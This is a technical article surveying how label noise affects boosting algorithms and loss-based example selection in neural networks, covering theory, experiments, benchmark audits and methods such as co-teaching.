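Suppose the booster minimizes exponential loss with $\gamma = 0.05$ and 10% noise, so that each point has one copy labelled $-1$ for every nine labelled $+1$. Without noise, the booster could raise the vote for $x_1$ without limit. At a vote of 100, the puller and penalizers would have margins of 5, and the loss would be close to zero. With noise, the same vote would give the flipped copy of the large-margin point a loss of $\exp(100)$. Losses this large hold the vote for $x_1$ down to about 1.3, which leaves the puller and penalizers with margins of only about 0.06.

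The booster can still lower the loss by voting for $x_2$, because each unit of that vote adds 0.25 to the puller's margin and takes only 0.05 from each penalizer's. The combination with the lowest loss is $1.27x_1 + 2.01x_2$, with an average loss of 0.839, compared with 0.866 for the best vote that uses $x_1$ alone. It gives the puller a score of 0.57 and each penalizer a score of −0.04, so two of the four points are now misclassified.

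The logistic loss fails on the same four points. Its best combination is $2.92x_1 + 3.54x_2$, which gives each penalizer a score of −0.03.

Convexity matters because an example's weight is the steepness of the loss at its margin. A convex loss that falls as the margin grows is at least as steep at −5 as at −1, so an example never loses weight by becoming more wrong. Long and Servedio describe the result as a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones. The booster misclassifies two penalizers by a small margin to avoid a larger loss on the flipped labels.

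Stopping early does not help. In a longer version of *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) rotate the four points so that the bad solution lies along a single coordinate. The booster then chooses that coordinate and reaches the bad solution in its first round.

They also prove, using a different dataset, a similar failure for boosters that limit the total size of the votes in advance. But that argument works even without noise, because with a small enough $\gamma$ the fixed limit keeps the booster from fitting the clean data, so the result is better evidence against fixed limits than against convex losses under noise.

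The theorem uses weak classifiers that return real numbers, so Long and Servedio tested ones that output only $+1$ or $-1$. They built 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 features. A majority vote over the features always gave the true label. A quarter of the examples were large-margin points, on which all 21 features matched the label. Another quarter were pullers, on which only the first 11 features matched it. The rest were penalizers, on which 5 of the first 11 features and 6 of the last 10 matched it. A booster that relies too heavily on the first 11 features therefore gets the penalizers wrong.

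In one experiment, 10% of the labels were flipped and each booster ran for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, which gives every misclassified example the same weight before rescaling. The majority vote would have disagreed with about 10% of the noisy labels. Gentler weighting reduced the error, but most of the excess over that 10% remained.

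### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure in the theorem comes from the model, which is a weighted sum of two fixed features. Many later papers had summarised the theorem as "noise defeats convex boosters". But when Mansour, Nock and Williamson changed the model and kept the convex loss and the general boosting procedure, the failure disappeared.

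A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its own score. On the four-point dataset, even a tree with no splits classifies every point correctly. At 10% noise, 90% of the labels in its single region are $+1$, so it gives every point the same positive score. Under the exponential loss, the best score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 = 1.10$. The weighted sum cannot give every point this score, because a score of 1.10 on the large-margin point forces small scores elsewhere unless the sum uses $x_2$.

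The argument extends to larger trees. If a share $p$ of the true labels in a region is positive, the expected share after random noise is

$$\tilde p = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, the share after noise is 0.62, still above one half. Noise below 50% moves the share towards one half but never across it, so with a symmetric loss each region keeps its correct prediction. In experiments on the four-point data, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers reached the best possible prediction for every loss tested, while linear models dropped to 50% accuracy once $\gamma$ was small enough.

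The wrong labels still have half the weight in the tree with no splits, because the vote satisfies the same zero-slope condition. They do no harm there, since every flipped copy has the same input as nine correct ones and no classifier can separate them. A large weight on wrong labels therefore does damage only when the model can respond to it badly. An overly simple model may shift its boundary and misclassify correctly labeled examples, as on the four points, while a flexible enough model may isolate the wrong labels and reproduce them.

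Mansour and colleagues avoid the second problem by assuming that the training data cover every possible input, with the right proportion of flipped labels at each one. In real data, most inputs appear only once, so a flexible model can fit a wrong label without contradicting any other example. Dietterich's boosted trees were much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, and they still did badly.

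Long and Servedio's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a convex loss must fail with large trees or neural networks, and the reply by Mansour and colleagues doesn't imply that such models are safe on a finite dataset. They also disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already noted that a model free to choose any score could keep the loss equally low on all errors, and Mansour and colleagues accept that someone who needs a linear model may have to use a non-convex loss.

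### Giving up on repeated mistakes

A booster with a non-convex loss can reduce an example's weight as the model's error on it grows. Freund (2001) introduced one such booster, BrownBoost, in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*. He derived it from boost-by-majority by taking the limit where each round's contribution is infinitely small, which leads to the equations of Brownian motion.

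BrownBoost runs on a clock. The user chooses a total time $c$, and each round uses up some of it. An example with margin $m$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(m+s)^2}{c}\right)$$

where $s$ is the time remaining. This is a bell curve with its peak at a margin of $-s$. Early in training the peak lies far below zero, so even a badly misclassified example can gain weight. As time runs out, the peak moves towards the decision boundary, and examples far on the wrong side lose weight. With $c = 4$ and $s = 1$, the weight is 1 at a margin of −1, 0.37 at −3 and 0.02 at −5. AdaBoost's weight rises over the same range.

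$c$ determines how much training error the booster tolerates. A user who expects 10% of the labels to be wrong can choose $c$ so that the booster gives up on about 10% of the examples. This works if weak classifiers repeatedly disagree with the wrong labels and agree with the correct ones often enough. They may not agree often enough with the correct label of an example from a rare group, and BrownBoost would then give up on that example too.

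Freund later proposed RobustBoost, which also uses a non-convex loss that changes during training. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) reports that RobustBoost tolerated label noise significantly better than AdaBoost or LogitBoost.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, compared two convex boosters with two non-convex ones on a satellite-image dataset. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With 1,126 training examples, 20% label noise lowered this area from 0.976 to 0.946 for AdaBoost and from 0.973 to 0.966 for the most robust non-convex booster. With 4,504 examples and no added noise, both convex boosters reached 0.983, while the non-convex ones reached 0.977 and 0.976. Giving up on examples, as the non-convex boosters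 do, can therefore reduce accuracy slightly when the labels are good.

### Capping the weights

Smooth boosting limits how much weight any single example can have. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, used it to build learning algorithms that tolerate malicious noise, in which an adversary can replace a share of the examples with any inputs and labels.

Suppose the booster never gives any of the 100 examples more than twice its uniform weight. The 20 mislabeled ones then hold at most 40% of the total weight, so the true rule has a weighted error of at most 0.4 and the weak learner can still return it. In general, if a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, a cap of $K$ times the uniform weight keeps the true rule's weighted error below one half whenever $K\eta$ is below one half.

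The cap also limits how accurate the booster can become. One way to enforce it is to give every misclassified example a weight of 1 before rescaling and every other example a weight between 0 and 1. If $d$ is the average of these weights, then after rescaling no example has more than $1/d$ times its uniform weight, and the booster disagrees with at most a fraction $d$ of the recorded labels. To keep the cap at 2.5, the booster has to stop when $d$ falls to 0.4, and it could then still be wrong on up to 40% of the recorded labels. Continuing until $d$ is 0.05 would lower that bound to 5%, which is much better on clean data, but it would also allow weights of 20 times uniform, and a few wrong labels could then dominate.

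This is why smooth boosting tolerates noise only up to a limit. Long and Servedio note that the tolerable rate of malicious noise depends on $\gamma$, the margin by which the weak classifiers can separate the clean data. In their own theorem, they fix the noise rate and then choose a small $\gamma$, so the two results are compatible. MadaBoost follows the weighting rule in the previous paragraph, but it still had 27% training error in their experiment.

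In *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, Gavinsky (2003) made a smooth booster adaptive, like AdaBoost. He studied agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about which labels are wrong, and proved a lower limit on the error that any booster can reach in this setting. His algorithm comes within a constant factor of that limit.

### Branching programs and uniform noise

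Some boosters tolerate random classification noise at any rate below 50%, however small $\gamma$ is. Kalai and Servedio introduced the first, and Long and Servedio developed simpler versions. These boosters build a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can rejoin. Each weak classifier sends examples down different branches, and the next classifier trains on the examples that reach its node.

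The method depends on the noise being uniform. A classifier with a true error of $r$ on some group of examples has an expected error of $\eta + (1-2\eta)r$ against the noisy labels. At a noise rate of $\eta = 0.2$, true errors of 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.26 and 0.38. The noise shrinks the difference between classifiers but does not change which is better, so the booster can rank them by their measured errors as long as each group has enough examples.

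Such a booster guarantees an accuracy just under $1-\eta$. If the noise rate $\eta$ is below 25% by some fixed amount, that accuracy is above 75%, so on the four-point datasets the booster classifies every point correctly. But Kalai and Servedio also proved that no efficient booster that uses the weak learner as a black box can guarantee more than $1-\eta$ accuracy on the true labels, which is 80% at 20% noise.

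Long and Servedio expected these boosters to suit large datasets best, because dividing the examples among nodes leaves less data for each classifier.

### When some inputs are noisier than others

Labelling errors are rarely uniform. For example, Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that an annotator is more likely to mistake a handwritten "e" for an "a" if it is cursive. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input $x$ its own probability $\eta(x)$ of a wrong label. The learner knows only that none of these probabilities exceeds some limit $\eta$ below one half. The known branching-program boosters for random noise do not work under Massart noise, because a classifier with lower measured error can have higher true error.

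Error-based weights also make the noise worse on exactly the inputs that the model already gets right. Suppose an input has a 30% chance of a wrong label, and the booster predicts its true label with a score of $v$. Under the capped weights above, a wrong label has a weight of 1 and a correct one might have a weight of $\exp(-v)$. The share of the input's weight that sits on the wrong label is then

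$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\exp(-v)}$$

Wrong labels' share of the weight is 30% at a score of 0, 50% at a score of 0.85 and 76% at a score of 2. Beyond 0.85, the wrong label carries more weight in the weak learner's training than the right one. Capping individual weights does not prevent this, because the correct label loses weight while the wrong one stays at the cap.

Diakonikolas and colleagues designed a booster that removes an input from training once its score gets close to this crossing point. It removes the input whichever label it has, because keeping only the examples that contradict the current prediction would leave only wrong labels whenever the prediction is right. If the error on the removed inputs is too high, the booster lowers its confidence on them and returns them to training. The weak learner must also handle Massart noise.

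The booster's final error against the recorded labels is close to $\eta$, the highest noise rate on any input, which can be far above the lowest possible error. If 1% of inputs have a 30% chance of a wrong label and the rest have none, the true rule disagrees with only 0.3% of the labels, but the booster is still only guaranteed an error of about 30%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster using the weak learner as a black box can guarantee much better, even when very few inputs are noisy. Their proof uses a rule that gives nearly every input the same answer, and hides a few noisy inputs among those with that common answer. To learn the rare answer, the booster has to reduce the weight of examples labeled with the common one. This also reduces the weight of the correct labels on the noisy inputs, until the wrong labels there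 can outweigh them.

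## Does the same failure appear in large neural networks?

Unlike a booster, a neural network trained by gradient descent can make progress without reweighting. Developers who select its training examples by loss often do so to save computation. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output and loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as long. If an example's loss is already low, the developers can skip its backward pass.

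### Selective Backprop

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, built a method called Selective Backprop on this idea. It runs the forward pass on every example and compares the loss with a record of recent losses. The share of recent losses that are no larger is the example's percentile $u$, a number between 0 and 1. The method then keeps the example for the backward pass with probability

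$$P(\text{keep}) = u^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how selective the method is. On average it keeps $1/(\beta+1)$ of the examples, or all of them at $\beta = 0$, half at $\beta = 1$ and a third at $\beta = 2$. With $\beta = 2$, an example with the largest loss almost always gets a backward pass, one with the median loss gets it 25% of the time, and one at the 10th percentile of loss gets it 1% of the time.

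Selective Backprop doesn't rescale the gradients to cancel the uneven selection, so it changes the objective. The example with the largest loss gets $\beta + 1$ times the weight it would have if the method kept the same number of examples at random. The weights depend on the rank of the loss rather than its size, so they can't grow without limit as AdaBoost's can.

According to *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023), if training on a full batch of $M$ examples takes $M$ units of time, selecting $m$ of them and training on those takes $M/3 + m$. Keeping a third of the examples therefore takes two thirds of the usual time per pass over the data.

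On clean data, focusing on the examples a model gets wrong can speed up training. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, and reached their target error rates about 3.4 times as fast as with standard training. On CIFAR-10, training was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. They suggest that the method works best on datasets with many redundant or easy examples.

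With 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the method's final accuracy was comparable to that of standard training. With 20% flipped, the network overfitted to the wrong labels and its final test error rose.

### CIFAR-10 with corrupted examples

Hu and colleagues tested higher rates of corruption. They trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes over the data) and averaged the results over five random seeds. In some experiments they gave 25% or 50% of the images a label drawn at random from the ten classes. Since a random draw picks the true class one time in ten, about 22.5% or 45% of the labels were wrong. In others they kept the labels but replaced the images with random noise or rearranged their pixels.

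The table shows the lowest test error, in percent, that each method reached. The last column is for the version of loss-based importance sampling that selects at most a third of the examples.

| Training data | Uniform | Selective Backprop, half kept | Selective Backprop, a third kept | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.39 | 4.81 |
| 25% random labels | 8.53 | 9.03 | 12.28 | 8.65 |
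| 50% random labels | 13.27 | 14.66 | 33.73 | 13.20 |
| 25% noise images | 5.27 | 5.68 | 7.18 | 5.35 |
| 50% noise images | 6.72 | 8.47 | 17.92 | 6.89 |
| 25% shuffled pixels | 4.98 | 5.48 | 6.31 | 5.71 |
| 50% shuffled pixels | 6.88 | 7.71 | 9.95 | 6.95 |

With clean labels, training with Selective Backprop on a third of the examples raised the error by only 0.11 percentage points, and the network needed a third as many backward passes to get close to the standard result. The same setting raised the error by 3.75 points with 25% random labels and by more than 20 points with 50%. Selective Backprop makes fewer updates per epoch than standard training, but the clean-label result suggests that this alone raises the error only slightly. These are the lowest errors at any point in training, so stopping earlier would not have removed the difference.

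The results depended heavily on the fraction of examples kept. When half were kept and 50% of the labels were random, the error was 14.66%, and the network came within 20% of the best error from standard training 1.5 times as fast as standard training did. When a third were kept, it never came that close.

Hu and colleagues also tracked the share of corrupted examples in each training batch when 25% of the data was corrupted. The share stayed at 25% in uniform training. Both loss-based methods consistently selected a higher share for all three kinds of corruption.

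The selection rule determines how high this share can go. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and those examples have the largest losses. Their percentiles then run from $1-\eta$ to 1, and they make up

$$1-(1-\eta)^{\beta+1}$$

of the selected examples. With 22.5% wrong labels, that is 40% when the method keeps half the examples and 53% when it keeps a third. With 45% wrong labels, the figures are 70% and 83%.

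This helps explain the 33.73% error. Under uniform training with 45% of the labels wrong, the true class has 55% of the labels and each of the nine other classes has 5%, so the network can learn the majority answer. If 83% of the selected labels are wrong, the true class has 17% and each of the others has about 9%. The true class is still the most common, but it is less than twice as common as each other class, compared with eleven times under uniform training.

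Later work found the same concentration on wrong labels. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) counted how often each method selected each example in CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, and found that loss-driven methods repeatedly selected the same mislabelled examples. *Step-E* (2025) does the opposite and gradually removes the examples with the highest losses. This raised accuracy by more than seven points over standard training on a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors.

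### Why importance sampling did less damage

The importance sampling method that Hu and colleagues tested comes from *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*. The method draws a large pool of $B$ examples at random, scores each one, and then draws a smaller training batch of $b$ examples in proportion to their scores. Hu and colleagues used the loss as the score and left out the factor that corrects for uneven sampling, so their version also changes the objective. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) links loss-based sampling to minimising a soft maximum of the losses, which is similar to the worst-case objectives described earlier.

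Unlike Selective Backprop, the method can turn itself off. It samples by loss only when it estimates that doing so will reduce the variance of the gradient enough to justify the extra computation. If $g_i$ is the probability of drawing example $i$ from the pool, the estimate is

$$\tau = B\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i^2$$

This is how many times larger a uniformly sampled batch would have to be to reduce the variance by the same amount. It equals 1 when all the losses are equal and about 3.3 for losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6. The gain is certain to outweigh the extra computation when $\tau$ is above $1 + B/(3b)$, which is 2 for a pool three times the size of the batch.

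With 50% random labels, importance sampling had a test error of 13.20%, almost the same as uniform training, and gave no speed-up. Hu and colleagues believe that the method had automatically switched off for most steps. This is plausible because the formula gives $\tau = 1/s$ when a fraction $s$ of the pool has the same large loss and the rest has almost none. If the 45% of examples with wrong labels had the large losses, $\tau$ would be only 2.2, and it would be lower still if the other examples also had some loss.

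The switch gives much less protection when wrong labels are rare, because it measures whether the losses are uneven and can't separate mislabelled examples from hard ones worth learning from. If only 2% of the examples have a large loss and all of them are mislabelled, $\tau$ is 50, so the method will turn on sampling and draw mostly wrong labels.

### Selecting by uncertainty

Hu and colleagues tried to fix Selective Backprop by replacing the loss with the entropy of the network's prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and reaches $\ln 10 = 2.30$ when all ten classes are equally probable.

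Entropy does not depend on the recorded label. If the network assigns a high probability to "cat" for a photograph labeled "dog", the loss is large but the entropy is small, so the entropy version rarely selects that photograph. With 50% random labels, this version needed half as many backward passes as standard training to come within 20% of its best error.

Using entropy instead of loss did not help with noise images. With 50% noise images, the entropy version did slightly worse than the loss version. A network is likely to be uncertain about an image of random pixels, so such images can have high entropy as well as high loss. Ignoring the label is therefore not enough to distinguish hard examples from corrupted ones.

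### When a network can fit every example

The experiments above measured the best error during training. If training continues until the network fits every example, the example weights may matter much less. The weights affect which examples a linear classifier with two features gets wrong, because it usually can't fit all the labels, whereas a large network often can.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They multiplied the loss of one class by a constant, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 models with different loss weights gave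 the same answer, compared with 78% of models with the same loss weights but different random starting points.

The cross-entropy loss helps to explain this. Once an example has a large margin $m$, its loss is close to $\exp(-m)$. Multiplying that loss by 256 gives $\exp(-(m-5.5))$, the same as reducing the margin by 5.5. This reduction matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach several hundred. For linear models, researchers have proved that the decision boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks.

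Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with 5% of the labels flipped in each class. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the flipped labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect by limiting how far the margins grew. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Removing examples from the training set did change the result, so a mining method that never trains on some examples can have a lasting effect even if reweighting does not.

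Their class weights were fixed, while loss-based weights change throughout training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss). The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only its proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every label, so any weighting rule that brings the training error to zero must end at those parameters.

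In an example with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, uniform training, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and weights that followed each digit's loss all led to the same parameters. Under the squared loss, very wide neural networks also provably end up with nearly the same predictions with or without reweighting. A penalty on the parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training data.

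The proofs assume that training continues for a very long time and that every example's weight settles at a value above zero, so they don't cover rules that permanently drop examples. They also don't cover Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used a parameter penalty, altered the images at random and reported the best error reached during training. The large differences in those experiments therefore don't contradict the theory.

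A network that fits every label has also memorised every wrong one, with or without upweighting. Loss weights affect when it learns each example. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), a small network learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under standard training, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The paper's mathematical model reaches the same final state with or without weights.

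Learning rare classes sooner is useful if training stops early. If the weights follow the loss, the same mechanism could make a network memorise wrong labels sooner, although Zhao and Thrampoulidis did not test this. Early stopping, which often keeps a network from fitting wrong labels, would then have to happen sooner.

### Robust training for known groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how much regularisation can matter. They divided each dataset into groups and trained on the worst-case mix of groups, which gave more weight to the group with the largest average loss. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that relies on the background gets this group wrong.

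The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Training | Average loss | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
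| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so there was little loss left to reweight. The group weights made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, although they did help on Waterbirds. When a strong penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example, the weights determined which errors remained, but average accuracy usually fell by one to three points.

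Regularisation therefore allows reweighting to help again, but also to do harm, because the weights affect the result whether or not the labels are right. Wrong labels are less of a problem for group weights than for weights on individual examples, because one wrong label can gain weight only by raising the average loss of its whole group. However, someone has to define the groups in advance.

### Large models trained for about one pass

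These studies trained networks many times on a small dataset. Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, and that can change which methods work. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters with and without weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training much as an L2 penalty does. Removing weight decay made training converge faster in one pass over 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it severely worsened standard language models that predict the next token when they were trained for 96 passes over one billion tokens.

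In a single pass over the training data, the network has not seen the next example, so it cannot have memorised the answer. Its loss on new text stays well above zero because earlier words rarely determine the next one completely. The network therefore has to accept higher loss on some examples to reduce it on others, and the weights affect which ones. This leaves no reason to expect the weights to lose their effect as they did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. A faulty example that appears only once can't be selected repeatedly, but a loss-based rule can still give extra weight to all the faulty examples in the data.

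Without such a rule, random noise seems to do little damage. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that adding 5% random noise raised the next-token loss by only 0.2%, and training remained stable with 20%. Individual documents can also have little effect. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) examined Pythia 6.9B, a language model whose training set gave some sources extra weight. The model had memorised its training documents barely more than comparable documents it had never seen, regardless of their source's weight.

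Loss-based weights would give random noise more influence. Suppose 5% of the tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. No amount of training can bring the average loss on them below $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. If the other tokens have an average loss of 3, weighting in proportion to loss raises the noise's share of the weight from 5% to 16%. Training only on the 10% of tokens with the highest loss could raise that share to half.

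Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples, gives less predictable results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) estimated which examples most influenced how often four language models declined to answer. Upweighting or deleting those examples had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted, and changing the size of the weights had no consistent effect. Rewriting the examples worked better.

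None of these language-model experiments combined loss-based weights with wrong labels in a single pass, so the damage in that setting could be larger or smaller than Hu and colleagues measured.

### Better models and wrong labels

As a model improves, it stops failing on correctly labelled examples but should continue to disagree with wrong labels. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the model misses a fraction $r$ of the clean examples, and every wrong label counts as a failure, then the share of failures that come from wrong labels is

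$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + (1-\eta)\,r}$$

The next table uses 5% wrong labels.

| Clean examples missed | All measured failures | Share of failures with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 12% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 72% |

Every row uses the same data. When the model misses 40% of the clean examples, about seven out of eight failures are real mistakes, so upweighting failures mostly directs training to useful examples. When it misses 2%, nearly three out of four failures are wrong labels. A weighting rule that helps a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one trained on the same data, and testing the rule early in development may not reveal the problem.

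The calculation overstates the share if the model has memorised some wrong labels or learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, because those examples no longer count as failures. It also assumes the wrong labels are spread evenly. If annotators make more mistakes on difficult examples, the correctly labelled examples are easier, and the share can be higher than a model's overall error rate suggests.

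### Evidence from benchmark audits

Faulty examples can make up a large share of a strong model's failures on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and a model's change to the code counts as correct if it passes a set of software tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier benchmark (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

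In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. Its model o3 had not consistently solved these 138 in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, some tests required details that the task description never mentioned.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. The audit does not give the rate of flaws among the other 362, so it can't show exactly how much selecting by failure raised the share of flawed problems. The 59.4% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to concentrate on the problems a strong model gets wrong, and it comes from a set that experts had already cleaned.

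FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, written and checked by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, leaving 338 problems in the full set.

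This 42% is the share of all problems in the benchmark that had errors, not the share of the problems a model failed. The two shares would be about the same for a model that solves almost nothing, but the share among failed problems would be 100% for a model that solves every sound problem, because it can fail only on faulty ones. Not every error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, but the corrections raised scores while leaving the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts.

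Both benchmarks are test sets, so their errors distorted scores rather than training weights. The selection effect is the same in training data. If a developer had trained a model as strong as o3 on SWE-bench Verified and given extra weight to the 138 problems it often failed, they would have upweighted at least 82 problems whose tests reject correct code.

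## Can a training procedure tell a hard example from a wrong label?

Suppose a collection of skin photographs contains a picture that looks like an ordinary mole but is labeled "melanoma". The label may be right, since an early melanoma can resemble a harmless mole, or someone may have entered the wrong diagnosis. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that even experienced dermatologists may disagree about skin lesions unless they examine the tissue. The model's loss on this picture and label is the same whether the label is right or wrong, so no rule based on the current loss alone can distinguish the two cases.

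More computation on the same data does not remove this limit. If the rest of the training set is also the same, the two training runs are identical, with the same gradients and losses throughout. Telling the cases apart requires either outside information, such as a verified diagnosis, or an assumption about how wrong labels usually differ from rare but correct ones. Such an assumption can hold on average and still fail for a particular picture.

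Wrong labels can outnumber hard examples even when annotators rarely make mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of cats and 50 of lynxes, and annotators label every lynx correctly but label 1% of the cats as lynxes. Then 100 of the 150 photographs labelled "lynx" show cats. A model that predicts "cat" for all 150 has a high loss on each of them. Discarding them removes every lynx along with the 100 wrong labels, while upweighting them gives two thirds of the extra weight to wrong labels. Capping the weights, as smooth boosting does, limits the influence of the wrong labels but does not distinguish the lynxes from the mislabelled cats.

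### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

A useful assumption is that neural networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks learn simple patterns first. Thousands of correctly labelled cat images push the parameters in similar directions, while cat images with random wrong labels push them in many different directions. A small loss early in training is therefore evidence that a label is right. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the smallest losses, which is the opposite of hard example mining.

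Loss becomes weaker evidence of whether a label is wrong as the network memorises wrong labels, because their losses become small too. A network that selects its own training examples by their small losses can also reinforce its mistakes. If it selects an example with a wrong label, training lowers that example's loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, addressed the second problem by training two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. If $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, the share of the batch that each network picks in epoch $T$ is

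$$R(T) = 1 - \epsilon\,\min(T/10,\;1)$$

At 50% noise, this share falls from 95% in the first epoch to 50% in the tenth, so the networks train on most of the data before they can memorise much of it.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The middle column gives results for self-paced MentorNet, an earlier method that selects small-loss examples using only one network.

| Wrong labels | Standard training | One network | Co-teaching |
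|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| 45%, all in one other class | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |

When the wrong labels are spread over all classes, one network achieves most of the improvement. The second network matters much more when all the mislabeled examples in a class carry the same wrong label. In that case, 55% of the class's examples keep the true label and 45% have the wrong one, so the mistakes form a pattern that a network may learn early.

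These accuracies are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, by which time standard training has memorised many wrong labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, standard training's accuracy was very high early on and then declined, so stopping it early would have reduced co-teaching's advantage.

Han and colleagues also assumed that the noise rate was known. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels, accuracy was 67% when they discarded 22.5% of the examples, 88% at 45%, 98% at 56%, and 69% at 68%. At the best setting, at least 11% of each batch was correctly labeled but discarded. That does little harm on MNIST, where each digit has thousands of similar examples.

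A loss function can apply a similar rule without removing any examples. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes two losses that stop pushing the model towards a recorded label, or push it away, when the model gives that label a very low probability. Its experiments use artificially corrupted datasets. Like BrownBoost, these losses cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one to which the model gives the same low probability.

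### The cost of discarding high losses

Many correctly labelled examples have no close neighbours in the training data. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarises earlier work arguing that a large fraction of the examples in typical datasets have features that occur only once. A network has to memorise such an example to predict it correctly. Small-loss selection relies on stopping the network before it memorises exceptions, so it is likely to discard these examples along with the mislabelled ones.

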